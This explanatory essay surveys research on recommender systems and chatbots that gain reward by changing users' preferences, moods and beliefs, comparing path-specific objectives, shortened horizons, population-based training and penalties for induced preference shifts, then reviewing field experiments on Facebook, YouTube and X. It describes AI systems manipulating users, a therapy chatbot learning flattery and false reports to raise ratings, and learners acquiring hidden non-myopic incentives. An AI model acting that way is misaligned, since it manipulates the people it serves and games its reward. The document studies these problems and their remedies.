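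Random recommendations cause drift because of how the simulation updates interests. After recommending an article, it adds 0.003 to the user's interest in that type of article, then rescales all the interests so that their squares sum to 1. For example, a user might have only two interests, 0.8 in sport and 0.6 in politics. With a larger step of 0.1 to make the effect visible, one sport article followed by one politics article changes these interests to about 0.79 and 0.62. An even-handed feed therefore makes the user's tastes more equal, even though nothing in the feed favours any outcome.

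Two sport articles in a row would change the interests to about 0.86 and 0.51. This user would have moved about twenty times as far from the starting interests as the one with the mixed feed, measured by cosine distance as in the experiment. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people their favourite topic, so under this rule it changes them more quickly than a poor one. The path-specific objective removes the extra drift caused by selecting for predictable users, but not the drift caused by giving people what they already like.

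The programmers wrote this effect into the simulation. Krueger and colleagues justify it by the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim seem more accurate. But the illusory truth effect concerns belief, and a real reader who kept seeing the same topic might get bored with it instead. The experiment shows that drift can continue after the incentive is removed if exposure increases interest, but it doesn't show how often exposure has that effect. Less drift also isn't necessarily better for users, and Farquhar and colleagues had no correct answer to score the outcomes against.

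### When another variable carries the same information

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that removing a control incentive can fail even more completely. They criticize the frozen preference model, where they describe the new objective as what the score would have been with the users' original opinions, "everything else being equal". They object that designers rarely specify what "everything else" includes.

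One example is a mobile game that sells weapons. Its algorithm matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon made the difference and buys it. The designer doesn't want to reward the algorithm for changing how the player ranks the weapons, so the designer scores it as if the player still had the original ranking.

Suppose a plain longsword costs 2 coins and a flashy sword costs 10, and the player starts out knowing that they are equally good. The player learns that swords are useful by losing to either one, but only the flashy sword changes how the player ranks the two. If the original ranking were put back, the player would buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so both opponents score 2 coins. The method therefore removes the algorithm's incentive to choose the flashy sword, but the tie also leaves it no reason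 to avoid that sword.

If the flashy sword were replaced with a flashy mace that is also no better than the longsword but needs different skills, a player who loses to the mace would both overrate it and start learning to use it.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking | Skill the player learns | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Weapons equal | Sword | 2 coins |
| Mace | Mace better | Mace | 10 coins |
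| Mace, with the original ranking put back | Weapons equal | Mace | Never observed |

The algorithm needs the last row to calculate its score, but no player is ever in the position that row describes. Its records fit two rules equally well. The missing entry would be 2 coins if players buy the weapon they rank highest, and 10 if they buy the weapon they know how to use. An algorithm that has learned the second rule will keep choosing the opponent with the mace, as if the designer had never changed the objective.

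The difficulty comes from *mutual information*, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If half of the players meet each opponent, a player's skill reveals nothing about the ranking in the sword example, but in the mace example it reveals the ranking completely, which is one bit of information. Armstrong and Gorman argue that such overlap tends to undermine the method. More data may not help much, because the few players who learn the mace without overrating it will be unusual. One might be an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and the algorithm's treatment of everybody would then depend on that artist's behaviour.

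The right response depends on which rule is true. If skill drives spending, the algorithm's model is correct and the changed ranking is a side effect, like the agitation caused by the popular article. If the ranking drives spending, the algorithm raises revenue through the forbidden path, but its model attributes that revenue to the permitted one. Purchase records can't separate the two cases, but an experiment might. The company could teach a random group of players to use the mace in a tutorial, without making them lose to it, and see what they buy.

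### Replies to the argument

Carey and colleagues, who made the original proposal, had themselves warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy for the protected one. The researchers behind the concept replied to the post, agreeing that a system can influence a variable as a side effect, especially when the variable and the score are statistically dependent. They renamed the "control incentive" the "instrumental control incentive" to make the distinction clearer. A further reply called the problem "more dangerous than that", because a system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

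Another commenter, who wrote the paper *Counterfactual Planning*, defended the method with an example. A site lines up five posts, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click on. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda posts get 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 0.97. With the user's original opinions restored, the panda posts would get only about 0.66, so the protected system shows cats.

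This result depends on pandas being the less popular choice at the start. If the first panda post got a click with probability 0.52, the panda posts would score about 1.04 even with the original opinions, and the protected system would show them. The commenter also points out that if every available post changes opinions, the system will change them no matter how it calculates its score.

The same commenter suggests treating the player's knowledge of the game like the ranking, so that the algorithm gets no credit for changes in either. This would close the loophole in the mace example, but the algorithm would also get no credit for teaching people to play. Each further variable the designer protects leaves the algorithm less to work on, and the commenter notes that choosing opponents at random would eventually be simpler.

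### What could count as evidence of stability

One example is enough to show that a person's state is not stable. If a site shows its readers ordinary popular articles and they end up distressed, their mood is not stable under that behaviour. Stability is much harder to prove because, as Farquhar and colleagues explain, a manipulable state is by definition unstable under some possible behaviour. A claim of stability can therefore cover only the behaviour that a particular system is likely to produce. Farquhar and colleagues call such claims contingent, empirical and a matter of degree.

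A trial with randomly chosen content can badly underestimate the harm a recommender will do. Suppose ten articles in a catalogue of 1,000 agitate readers. A random article then does harm 1 per cent of the time, and a trial with 300 random articles would find no harm about one time in twenty. Suppose also that a settled reader clicks on each of those ten with probability 0.52 and on every other article with probability 0.5 or less. A path-specific recommender will then always show a settled reader one of the ten, so the harm rate for these readers is 1 per cent in the trial and 100 per cent in use.

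A tester therefore has to use the content that the trained system would select. It also helps to compare each article's path-specific score with its measured effect on readers. If high-scoring articles agitate people no more often than others do, the system's choices should do little more harm than random ones. A link between score and agitation is the warning sign to expect from Armstrong and Gorman's argument. The tester would have to repeat the comparison as the catalogue and the audience change.

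Path-specific systems can be useful in such tests even if nobody intends to deploy them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using them to study side effects. Such a system gets no credit for changing the protected state, so if the baseline and the model are sound, any change it causes is a side effect. If an ordinary system with similar accuracy causes more change, the difference is a rough estimate of what the incentive contributes.

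The same paper names two cases where it might be reasonable to assume stability. One is a part of the system that engineers can isolate, such as the code that computes the reward. The other is a state that already withstands competing pressures, such as political preferences. The paper suggests that most people can think critically while parties, newspapers and friends pull them in different directions, but it offers this as a hypothesis and cites no evidence for it.

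The hypothesis is consistent with evidence that people can be talked out of political beliefs. Costello and colleagues' dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but they were designed to do that, so the result shows that such beliefs can be manipulated, not whether they are stable. A better reason to doubt the hypothesis is that a recommender changes the pressures on a person's opinions. Someone whose opinions stay steady while reading ten conflicting newspapers may still shift after a year with a feed that shows only the most agreeable one. The average opinion could also stay the same while a small group changed a great deal. Only field evidence can show how often either happens. Until designers have such evidence about their product, it is safer to treat political opinions as possibly unstable.

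Moods are much less likely to be stable, since a single headline can upset someone. One part of a person's state can therefore be stable while another is not, even when the designer has protected both in the same way.

### Influence that the person would welcome

The opposite complaint is that a path-specific objective gives no credit for changes that people want. Suppose the recommender can open with a beginner's chess lesson, which the reader clicks on with probability 0.4. The lesson gets the reader interested in chess, so the reader clicks on a chess article in each of the two later rounds with probability 0.9. The reader would welcome the new interest, and the site would receive 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.2 clicks on average instead of 1.5. But if the designer has classed the reader's interests as delicate, the lesson scores only 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.4, which is less than 1.5, so the recommender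 never offers it.

If the same lesson had a catchier title and a click probability of 0.52, it would score 1.52 and the recommender would show it. The recommender shows an item if it is popular enough before it has changed anyone, so the objective does not distinguish good influence, such as the chess lesson, from bad influence, such as the agitating article. The teacher in Carroll and colleagues' discussion of natural-shifts objectives loses credit for the same reason.

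The loss is small for a news site that can do its job without changing anybody, but much larger for a therapy chatbot whose users want to overcome a fear of flying. If the designer protects the user's whole state of mind, the chatbot gets no credit for the one result the user came for, and it may have nothing left to learn, like the signaller in the betting game.

A designer can avoid this by taking the requested change out of the protected state. Because the user has said what they want, it is no longer hard to specify a reward for reducing their fear of flying, and the chatbot can be rewarded for doing so. This restores the chatbot's incentive to influence the fear, along with the risk that it will merely persuade the user to report feeling better. Asking some weeks later whether the user has taken a flight would make it harder for the chatbot to earn the reward that way. The mace problem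 can also return, because fear of flying overlaps with caution in general. A chatbot could reduce the fear by making its user careless about every kind of risk, and the objective would reward the reduced fear without penalizing the carelessness.

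## Shortening the horizon or penalising predicted changes

A path-specific objective needs a causal diagram and a baseline, and a designer may not trust either. Two other remedies start from the ordinary score, such as the number of clicks a site actually receives. A designer can stop the system from looking far enough ahead to gain from changing people, or can predict how it would change them and subtract points for those changes.

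### How far ahead provoking starts to pay

The *horizon* is the number of steps, including the present one, whose rewards a system counts when it chooses an action. In the three-round reader example, a recommender with a horizon of one chooses a matching article, which gets 0.5 clicks, over a provoking one, which gets 0.1. With a horizon of two, it still chooses to match, because matching twice gets 1.0 clicks and provoking then matching gets 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. With a horizon of three, it provokes first, because that gets 1.7 clicks in total and constant matching gets 1.5. Over H rounds, provoking once and then matching gets 0.8H − 0.7 clicks and constant matching gets 0.5H, so provoking gets more clicks at every horizon of three or more.

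A discount factor γ works like a soft horizon. If the rounds never end and the agitation never fades, provoking loses 0.4 clicks now and gains 0.3γ/(1 − γ) later, so it raises the discounted total only if γ is above about 0.57.

How long the agitation lasts also matters. If the reader calmed down after one round, each provoking article would lose 0.4 clicks and gain 0.3, so it would reduce total clicks at any horizon.

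### Three effects of a longer horizon

Researchers have given conflicting advice about horizons. Krueger and colleagues favour *myopic* systems, which have a horizon of one, while Farquhar and colleagues describe one-step systems that still gain by influencing people. A 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender suggested that a longer horizon can remove some incentives. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on changing reward functions reconciles these views by separating three effects.

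A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes six lessons to change a pupil's mind, a system with a horizon of five lessons can't carry out the whole plan during training. But a short horizon limits only influence that needs a plan. A myopic recommender can still lead a reader through ever more extreme articles if each one is the most popular choice when it appears.

A longer horizon can also make influence optimal. With a horizon of two, the recommender can provoke its reader but loses clicks by doing so. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of problems in which nothing happens by chance. The person starts with one of two possible reward functions, and a particular action by the system permanently switches them to the other. Suppose the score adds up the ratings the person gives at each step, and some policy earns a higher average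 reward per step after the switch than any policy could earn without it. Then every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough.

The theorem holds because the loss from switching stops growing, while the gain recurs at every later step. In the reader example, the loss is 0.4 clicks and the gain is 0.3 clicks per step. The theorem does not cover changes that wear off, such as the agitation that fades after one round.

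The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a system with a longer horizon can take into account what it later loses by influencing people. Carroll and colleagues' example is clickbait, which gets attention now but destroys the reader's trust. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trusting reader clicks on a plain headline with probability 0.5 and on clickbait with probability 0.7. One piece of clickbait makes the reader distrust the site, and the probabilities fall to 0.2 and 0.3. A myopic recommender shows clickbait every time and gets 0.7 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.4 clicks on average in ten rounds, compared with 5 for plain headlines.

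A recommender with a horizon of two does better. It chooses a plain headline followed by clickbait, which gets 1.2 clicks, over clickbait twice, which gets 1.0. If it replans every round, it puts off the clickbait until the last round. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

They conclude that changing the horizon can't be relied on to remove every incentive to influence people. A site may even have no suitable horizon. If the loss of trust took effect one round later, a recommender would need a horizon of at least three to avoid clickbait, but with a horizon of three it would provoke the other reader. A longer horizon also helps only if the harm eventually lowers the recommender's score, which doesn't happen when a reader becomes miserable but keeps clicking.

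For a chatbot that gets a rating after every reply, a short horizon offers little protection. Flattery and false reports raise the rating immediately, so shortening the horizon doesn't remove the reward for them. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned its harmful behaviour from conversations in which it replied only once.

### How training can restore a longer horizon

A designer can set a short horizon and still get a system that behaves as if it had a long one. Krueger and colleagues study this as a case of *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a University of Cambridge seminar notice about an earlier version of their work, gives the example of a program that predicts when someone wants coffee. The program learns that the person has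 coffee in the morning, so it wakes them when they try to sleep in, which makes its prediction more accurate. Other shifts of this kind are welcome, such as when a good collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

The longer horizon can come from *population-based training*, the kind of selection that made the simulated recommenders change their users more in the earlier drift experiments. An inner loop trains each of several learners. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, an outer loop replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Even if the inner loop optimises only the present reward, the outer loop compares learners after their earlier actions have taken effect.

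Krueger and colleagues built a small test for this, based on the prisoner's dilemma. The learner plays each round against its own previous move and receives the following rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the present round and lowers the next round's reward by 1. A myopic learner should therefore defect, even though constant cooperation earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −0.5. Cooperating corresponds to provoking the reader, since the learner gives up reward now to reach a more rewarding state later. A supposedly myopic learner fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

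In another test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. The best prediction for a single step is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next step and becomes easy to predict. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance later.

Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. They often failed under population-based training with large populations, although the rewards and the inner loop's horizon had not changed. Shorter intervals between selection steps made failure more likely because the outer loop could select more often.

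The outer loop can be a human decision instead of an algorithm. Suppose a company tries two myopic recommenders for three rounds and keeps the one that gets more clicks. If a quirk of training makes one of them open with a provoking article, that one wins by 1.7 clicks to 1.5. A designer who relies on a short horizon therefore has to check how the company chooses between versions as well as how it trains each one.

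Population-based training sometimes caused failures even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop's horizon is no longer than the learner's. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection then exploits a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it is likely to be in the more rewarding state.

They found the same problem in Q-learning with no outer loop and a discount factor of zero. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time. In its experience, cooperation mostly followed cooperation, which earns 0, and defection mostly followed defection, which earns −0.5. Averaging over that experience can hide the immediate advantage of defecting. The learner always defected unless it began from a particular starting point, so these failures show that the problem can occur but not that it is common.

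Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which here moves each learner to another copy of the environment after every step. In the reader example, a recommender that provokes one reader gets 0.1 clicks and then moves to another reader, while a competitor gets the 0.8 clicks that follow. Selection therefore does not favour the recommender that provoked the reader.

Context swapping brought failures in both tests down to nearly the level of ordinary learners, and no Q-learning run cooperated most of the time. But with only ten learners and an interval of one step, learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The method also assumes that the copies are similar and don't affect one another. In the simulated recommender, the audiences grew apart, and context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift that selection caused. A real site would have to use separate groups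 of users as its copies, and these groups would affect one another because people in different groups send each other articles.

### Predicting how a new recommender would change its users

A penalty lets a system look far ahead but lowers its score for the changes it causes in people. To set the penalty, the designer has to know what those changes will be. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning to predict them from records of past interactions before deploying a new recommender.

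They represent a user's preferences at time t as a vector uₜ and each item as a vector x, so that the user values the item at xᵀuₜ. A neural network reads the lists of items that the user has seen and the choices the user made. It outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. An assumed choice model then converts those preferences into the probability of choosing each item on the next list:

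P(x) ∝ (share of x on the list) × exp(β xᵀuₜ).

The number β determines how consistently people choose what they value. Suppose half the list is sport, worth 1 to the user, and half is politics, worth 0. The user chooses sport 73 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 98 per cent if β is 4. Nobody has to record the preferences, because training adjusts the network until its predicted choices resemble the real ones.

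The designer can then test a recommender before anyone uses it. The recommender offers a list, the model simulates the user's choice, and both become part of the history for the next step. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of how the user's preferences would change.

### Turning the forecast into a penalty

Carroll and colleagues penalise departures from two reference courses for a user's preferences that they regard as reasonably safe, instead of trying to define which changes are bad. The first keeps the user's initial preferences. The second, which they call natural preference shifts, is the course that preferences would take under random recommendations. Ideally, they would use the preferences of someone who could see all the available content and fully control how their own preferences developed, but no such person exists.

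The distance from a reference is

D = Σₜ E[xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀuₜˢᵃᶠᵉ],

where xₜ is the item the user chooses under the new recommender, uₜ is the user's preferences at that time, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences in the reference course. D is large when the changed user likes the chosen items much more than the reference user would. Let ν₁ and ν₂ be the weights on the distances from the initial and natural preferences. Subtracting both penalties from the ordinary value gives

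(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × current value + ν₁ × initial value + ν₂ × natural value.

In the experiments, both weights are one third, so the three values count equally. The penalty is closely related to a path-specific objective, because two of its three terms score items using preferences from a fixed baseline or a trusted policy. It weakens the incentive to change people but doesn't remove it, because the remaining term still rewards the recommender for making people easier to satisfy, and all three terms score items that the changed user picked.

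In the reader example, a simpler penalty subtracts p clicks for every round in which the reader is agitated because of the recommender. Provoking once leads to two agitated rounds, so it scores 1.7 − 2p, while constant matching scores 1.5. The recommender therefore stops provoking if p is above 0.1. Over ten rounds, p must be above about 0.26 because provoking gains more over a longer horizon. A penalty of 0.3 is enough at any horizon because it cancels the whole gain from each agitated round.

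### A simulation with two attractive places

Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle and start near 130 degrees. Users choose most consistently around 270 degrees, where β is 4, with a weaker peak in consistency at 80 degrees, where β is 1. A recommender can therefore raise engagement by shifting users' preferences towards either peak. The users also tend to adopt preferences that they expect future lists to satisfy, an idea that Carroll and colleagues adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences.

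The prediction model learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each. It estimated preferences almost as well as a method that was given the true rules of the simulation. Its forecast for random recommendations also resembled what happened. The table shows the value achieved by recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. Each column uses a different set of preferences to value the chosen items.

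| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove users strongly away from their initial preferences and concentrated them in one region. The myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. Shortening the horizon reduced current engagement by 24 per cent, and adding the penalty to the long-horizon recommender reduced it by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this engagement "slightly lower", which understates a loss that many companies would not accept.

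The penalty kept users much closer to the reference courses than shortening the horizon did. However, the high sum in the last row is weaker evidence than it appears, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise those same three values. The sum shows that a recommender can learn to satisfy this objective, but whether its users are better off depends on whether the references are good ones. The references also differ from each other, because under random recommendations, preferences in this simulation drift away from where they started, in the opposite direction to where the unpenalised recommenders push them.

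The two remedies also work badly together, because a myopic recommender doesn't account for penalties that arrive later. In the reader example, the agitation begins in the round after the provoking article, so with a horizon of one round the penalty never affects the choice. The penalised myopic recommender in the simulation has the same weakness, and Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour as "somewhat arbitrary".

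### Dependence on past data

A company would rarely want to train an untested recommender on real people, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders entirely inside the learned model. They then compared the model's predictions with the results on the simulated users.

| Recommender trained in the model | Predicted sum | Actual sum | Predicted natural value | Actual natural value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
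| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.17 | 3.36 | 1.48 | −1.83 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 15.15 | 15.52 | 4.41 | 4.43 |

The model ranked the two recommenders correctly, as Carroll and colleagues rightly emphasise. But it accurately predicted the value of only the recommender that kept people near the references, and greatly overestimated the value of the one that moved them. Measured by natural preferences, it predicted a positive value for the second recommender when the actual value was negative. This is probably because a manipulative recommender moves users to preferences that are rare in the past data. The forecasts may therefore be least reliable for manipulative recommenders, which most need checking.

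Such an error can make a penalty ineffective if the recommender learns from real clicks but calculates the penalty from the model's predictions. Suppose a provoking article agitates every reader, but the model predicts that it agitates only three in ten. A penalty of 0.2 per agitated round, twice what the three-round example requires, would subtract only 0.3 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.12 clicks on average, so provoking would still score higher, by 1.58 to 1.5.

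Carroll and colleagues hope that a real company will have records from many different recommenders, which would let the model generalise to a new one. But those recommenders have already influenced the users, so a forecast that starts from today includes the effects of that influence. They therefore train another network to infer a user's initial preferences from later behaviour, and then simulate how that user would have developed under a different recommender. There is no record of what would really have happened, and the method recovers only the initial preferences, not the beliefs and moods that accompanied them.

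The choice model is another weak point, because different preferences can produce the same clicks. In the simulation, estimates remained good when the choice model was somewhat wrong, and poor predictions of choices helped reveal the error. Real people may depart from the model more seriously. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people give disproportionate weight to immediate gratification even when it conflicts with their longer-term goals. A model that treats every late-night click as a preference would count a reader's lapses as things the reader wants. They also cite evidence that choosing something can make people value it more, especially if their preferences were weak at first, so random recommendations would also shape people's preferences.

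### Comparing the remedies on four articles

The reader example shows how differently the remedies treat the same options. Besides the original provoking article, the recommender can show the popular agitating article, which gets 0.52 clicks at first, or the welcome chess lesson, which gets 0.4 clicks at first and 0.9 in each later round. It can also show a short questionnaire about favourite topics. The questionnaire gets no clicks and doesn't change the reader, but it lets the recommender choose better articles, which get 0.8 clicks each.

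In the table, the recommender offers one of these options in the first round and the best-matching articles afterwards. The penalty is 0.32 for each round in which the reader's mood or interests have changed. An option has to score more than 1.0 to beat constant matching under a horizon of two, and more than 1.5 under either of the other two remedies.

| First item | Horizon of two | Penalty of 0.32 | Path-specific objective |
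|---|---|---|---|
| Original provoking article | Not shown, 0.9 | Not shown, 1.06 | Not shown, 1.1 |
| Popular agitating article | Shown, 1.32 | Not shown, 1.48 | Shown, 1.52 |
| Chess lesson | Shown, 1.3 | Shown, 1.56 | Not shown, 1.4 |
| Questionnaire | Not shown, 0.8 | Shown, 1.6 | Shown, 1.6 |

The horizon of two rules out the questionnaire as well as attempts to change the reader, because both take a round to set up and have their benefit later. A short horizon most limits systems that have to plan a course of lessons or ask clarifying questions. Its advantage is that the designer needs no data about anyone's state of mind.

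The penalty handles all four cases well only because its size is between 0.31 and 0.35. A smaller penalty would allow the popular agitating article, and a larger one would block the chess lesson. The designer could instead penalise only agitation, but would then have to decide which changes are bad, which the reference courses were meant to avoid. The advantage of penalties over the path-specific objective is that they can discourage harmful side effects as well as deliberate influence. But they also give the system a reason to suppress changes that people make for themselves, such as the new interest in opera, unless the reference course predicts those changes.

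All the evidence on lost performance comes from simulations. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific recommenders lost no meaningful accuracy, while the penalised recommender lost 30 per cent of its engagement in a simulation that Carroll and colleagues designed to reward manipulation. Because the simulations differ, we can't tell from these figures which remedy would reduce performance more on a real site.

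A penalty would be harder to apply to a chatbot than to a recommender. A recommender chooses from a list, and its users' own choices reveal something about their preferences. A chatbot can write anything, and it can change users' beliefs in ways that may never show up in their choices. The designer would need a model that predicts how much a conversation will shift someone's beliefs. The language models tested in *The Hidden Puppet Master* predicted such shifts poorly, so a penalty based on their forecasts would often be too large or too small.

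## Measuring what happens to real people

Penalties, baselines and claims of stability all depend on facts about people that a simulation can't supply. A study of real users may answer any of three questions:

- Does the system change people?
- Does the change raise the system's score?
- Did training select the behaviour because of that gain?

A system can change people without the change helping it meet its objective. For example, a news site may upset its readers and lose clicks as a result. Even when the change does help, the system may not have chosen its action for that reason. The popular agitating article raised the site's clicks by upsetting the reader, but the path-specific recommender chose it only for its first-round clicks.

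### Which experiment answers which question

| Question | Experiment | Result in the three-round example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system change people? | Assign people to two versions at random and measure their state before and after | More readers are agitated in the group that saw the provoking article |
| Does the change raise the score? | Afterwards, show both groups the same items and compare the scores | The same matching article gets 0.8 clicks in one group and 0.5 in the other |
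| Did training select the behaviour for that reason? | Train one version with credit for the change and one without, and compare what they show | Only the version with credit provokes its readers |

Random assignment answers the first question because large groups formed by chance differ, on average, only in the version they use.

The second experiment needs more care because a recommender adapts to what each reader does, so readers who saw the provoking article would normally get different articles the following week. Any difference in clicks could then come from the articles rather than from a change in the readers. To prevent this, the company has to take the later articles from a list that doesn't depend on what each reader did before. It should also measure mood between the two stages, in case readers click more for another reason, such as a link they saved.

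The third experiment only approximates Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison, which needs users whose preferences cannot change. A company can instead train a second version of the system, either with a path-specific score or without the suspect feedback signal, and check whether that version shows the influential items less often.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Academic researchers and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several experiments on the two platforms during the 2020 US election. One of them, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced the usual ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Participants spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, the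 researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues kept the ranking but moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feed. The experiment included 23,377 users and ran from 24 September to 23 December. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2 per cent of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7 per cent for the comparison group. The time people spent on Facebook did not change significantly, and neither did any of eight measures of political attitudes.

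Researchers usually report such effects in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how widely people differ. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 s.d. of zero. The eighth, for vote choice and views of the candidates, was 0.056 s.d. and less precise. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more on any of the eight measures. An effect of 0.12 s.d. would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

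These null results are informative because the experiments were large and changed what people saw. However, political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of the median Facebook user's feed. The average treated participant saw 92 like-minded posts a day, 51 fewer than the average comparison participant. If political posts were as common among those 51 as in the rest of the feed, the treatment removed only three or four political posts a day.

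People also get political information from television, friends and other websites, and many have settled views by the last weeks of a presidential campaign. In the chronological-feed experiment, participants' friends still had the ordinary ranking, which could affect what those friends shared. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists this among the researchers' explanations, along with the possibility that three months was too short.

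Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because they considered it unethical to increase it, and they note that increasing it may not have an equal and opposite effect. They also can't rule out effects that Facebook had on people before the experiment. They found no difference in results between people who had joined Facebook earlier and those who had joined later, which is some evidence against a gradual build-up, but everyone in the study was already a user.

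The chronological-feed result is relevant to Russell's argument about click objectives. Facebook's ranking kept people on the site for longer, but removing it did not measurably change their politics. We would expect this if the ranking keeps people on the site mostly by matching tastes they already have. The study did not test that explanation, though, and a recommender could still increase use by changing habits or moods that a survey of political attitudes doesn't cover.

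### Half an hour on a copy of YouTube

Outside researchers can study a recommender by building a copy of it. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with recommendations collected from YouTube itself. Their four experiments had 8,883 participants in total and covered gun control and the minimum wage.

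Three of the experiments tested *filter bubbles*, in which a recommender keeps offering material similar to what someone has already watched. Participants answered questions about their opinions and returned a week later to watch up to five videos, choosing each new one from four recommendations. The slanted algorithm usually recommended three videos that took the same side as the previous one, while the balanced algorithm recommended two from each side. The fourth experiment tested *rabbit holes* by assigning people to a series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

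The recommendations affected which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on political attitudes. The assigned first video did shift some opinions among ideological moderates, so the outcome measures could detect a change.

Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. Liu and colleagues say their results don't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of susceptible people. They also say earlier versions of YouTube's algorithm may have had effects that later changes removed. But their evidence counts against the claim that slanted recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people.

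The researchers built the slanted algorithm themselves and deliberately made it more one-sided than YouTube's. The experiments therefore test how people respond to a particular kind of recommendation. They don't show what YouTube's training process rewards, or whether YouTube's recommender would have learned to polarise viewers if that had been possible.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that did find a political effect. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active US users and paid them to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. They did not need X's cooperation because users could choose between the two feeds. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed before the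 study.

The results depended on where people started. Among those who began with the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm had the following effects, compared with staying put:

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on |
|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 s.d. |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 s.d. |
| Belief that the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 s.d. |
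| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 s.d. |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 s.d. |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No significant effect |

Switching the algorithm on made people 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Among people who started with the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these political attitudes.

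Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and fewer from news organisations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher, a rise of 60 per cent. Someone who later switched the algorithm off would still see those accounts, which may explain why switching it off changed so little.

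The three-round example shows why a switch-off experiment can miss this kind of effect. Suppose a site has already provoked all its readers, and their agitation never fades. Researchers then stop showing provoking articles to a randomly chosen half. Both halves still click on matching articles with probability 0.8, so the researchers find no effect, even though provoking the readers had raised that probability from 0.5. To see the rise, they would have to study people who had not yet used the site.

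The same explanation could reconcile the X and Facebook results, but it isn't the only one. People had chosen their original feeds, and those who preferred the chronological one may respond differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control. Neither the Facebook study nor the X study found that the platform's algorithm changed hostility between the parties. The attitudes that changed on X were about policy and current events, and these are probably easier to shift in seven weeks than hostility is.

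The key comparison on X involved only 626 people who stayed on the chronological feed and 580 who switched. The estimated combined effect was 0.12 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be as small as a third of the estimate or nearly twice the estimate.

The shift in users' opinions may persist partly because they still follow the new accounts, whose conservative posts could keep their opinions from drifting back. A company could test this by restoring the old list of followed accounts for a random half of the users and asking both halves about their opinions again a few months later.

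The X experiment therefore answers the first question with a qualified yes but leaves the other two open. Engagement rose when the algorithm was on, but posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average. The study can't show whether people used X more because their opinions had changed or because the posts were more entertaining. It also doesn't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts, which could result from training for engagement or from a decision by the company.

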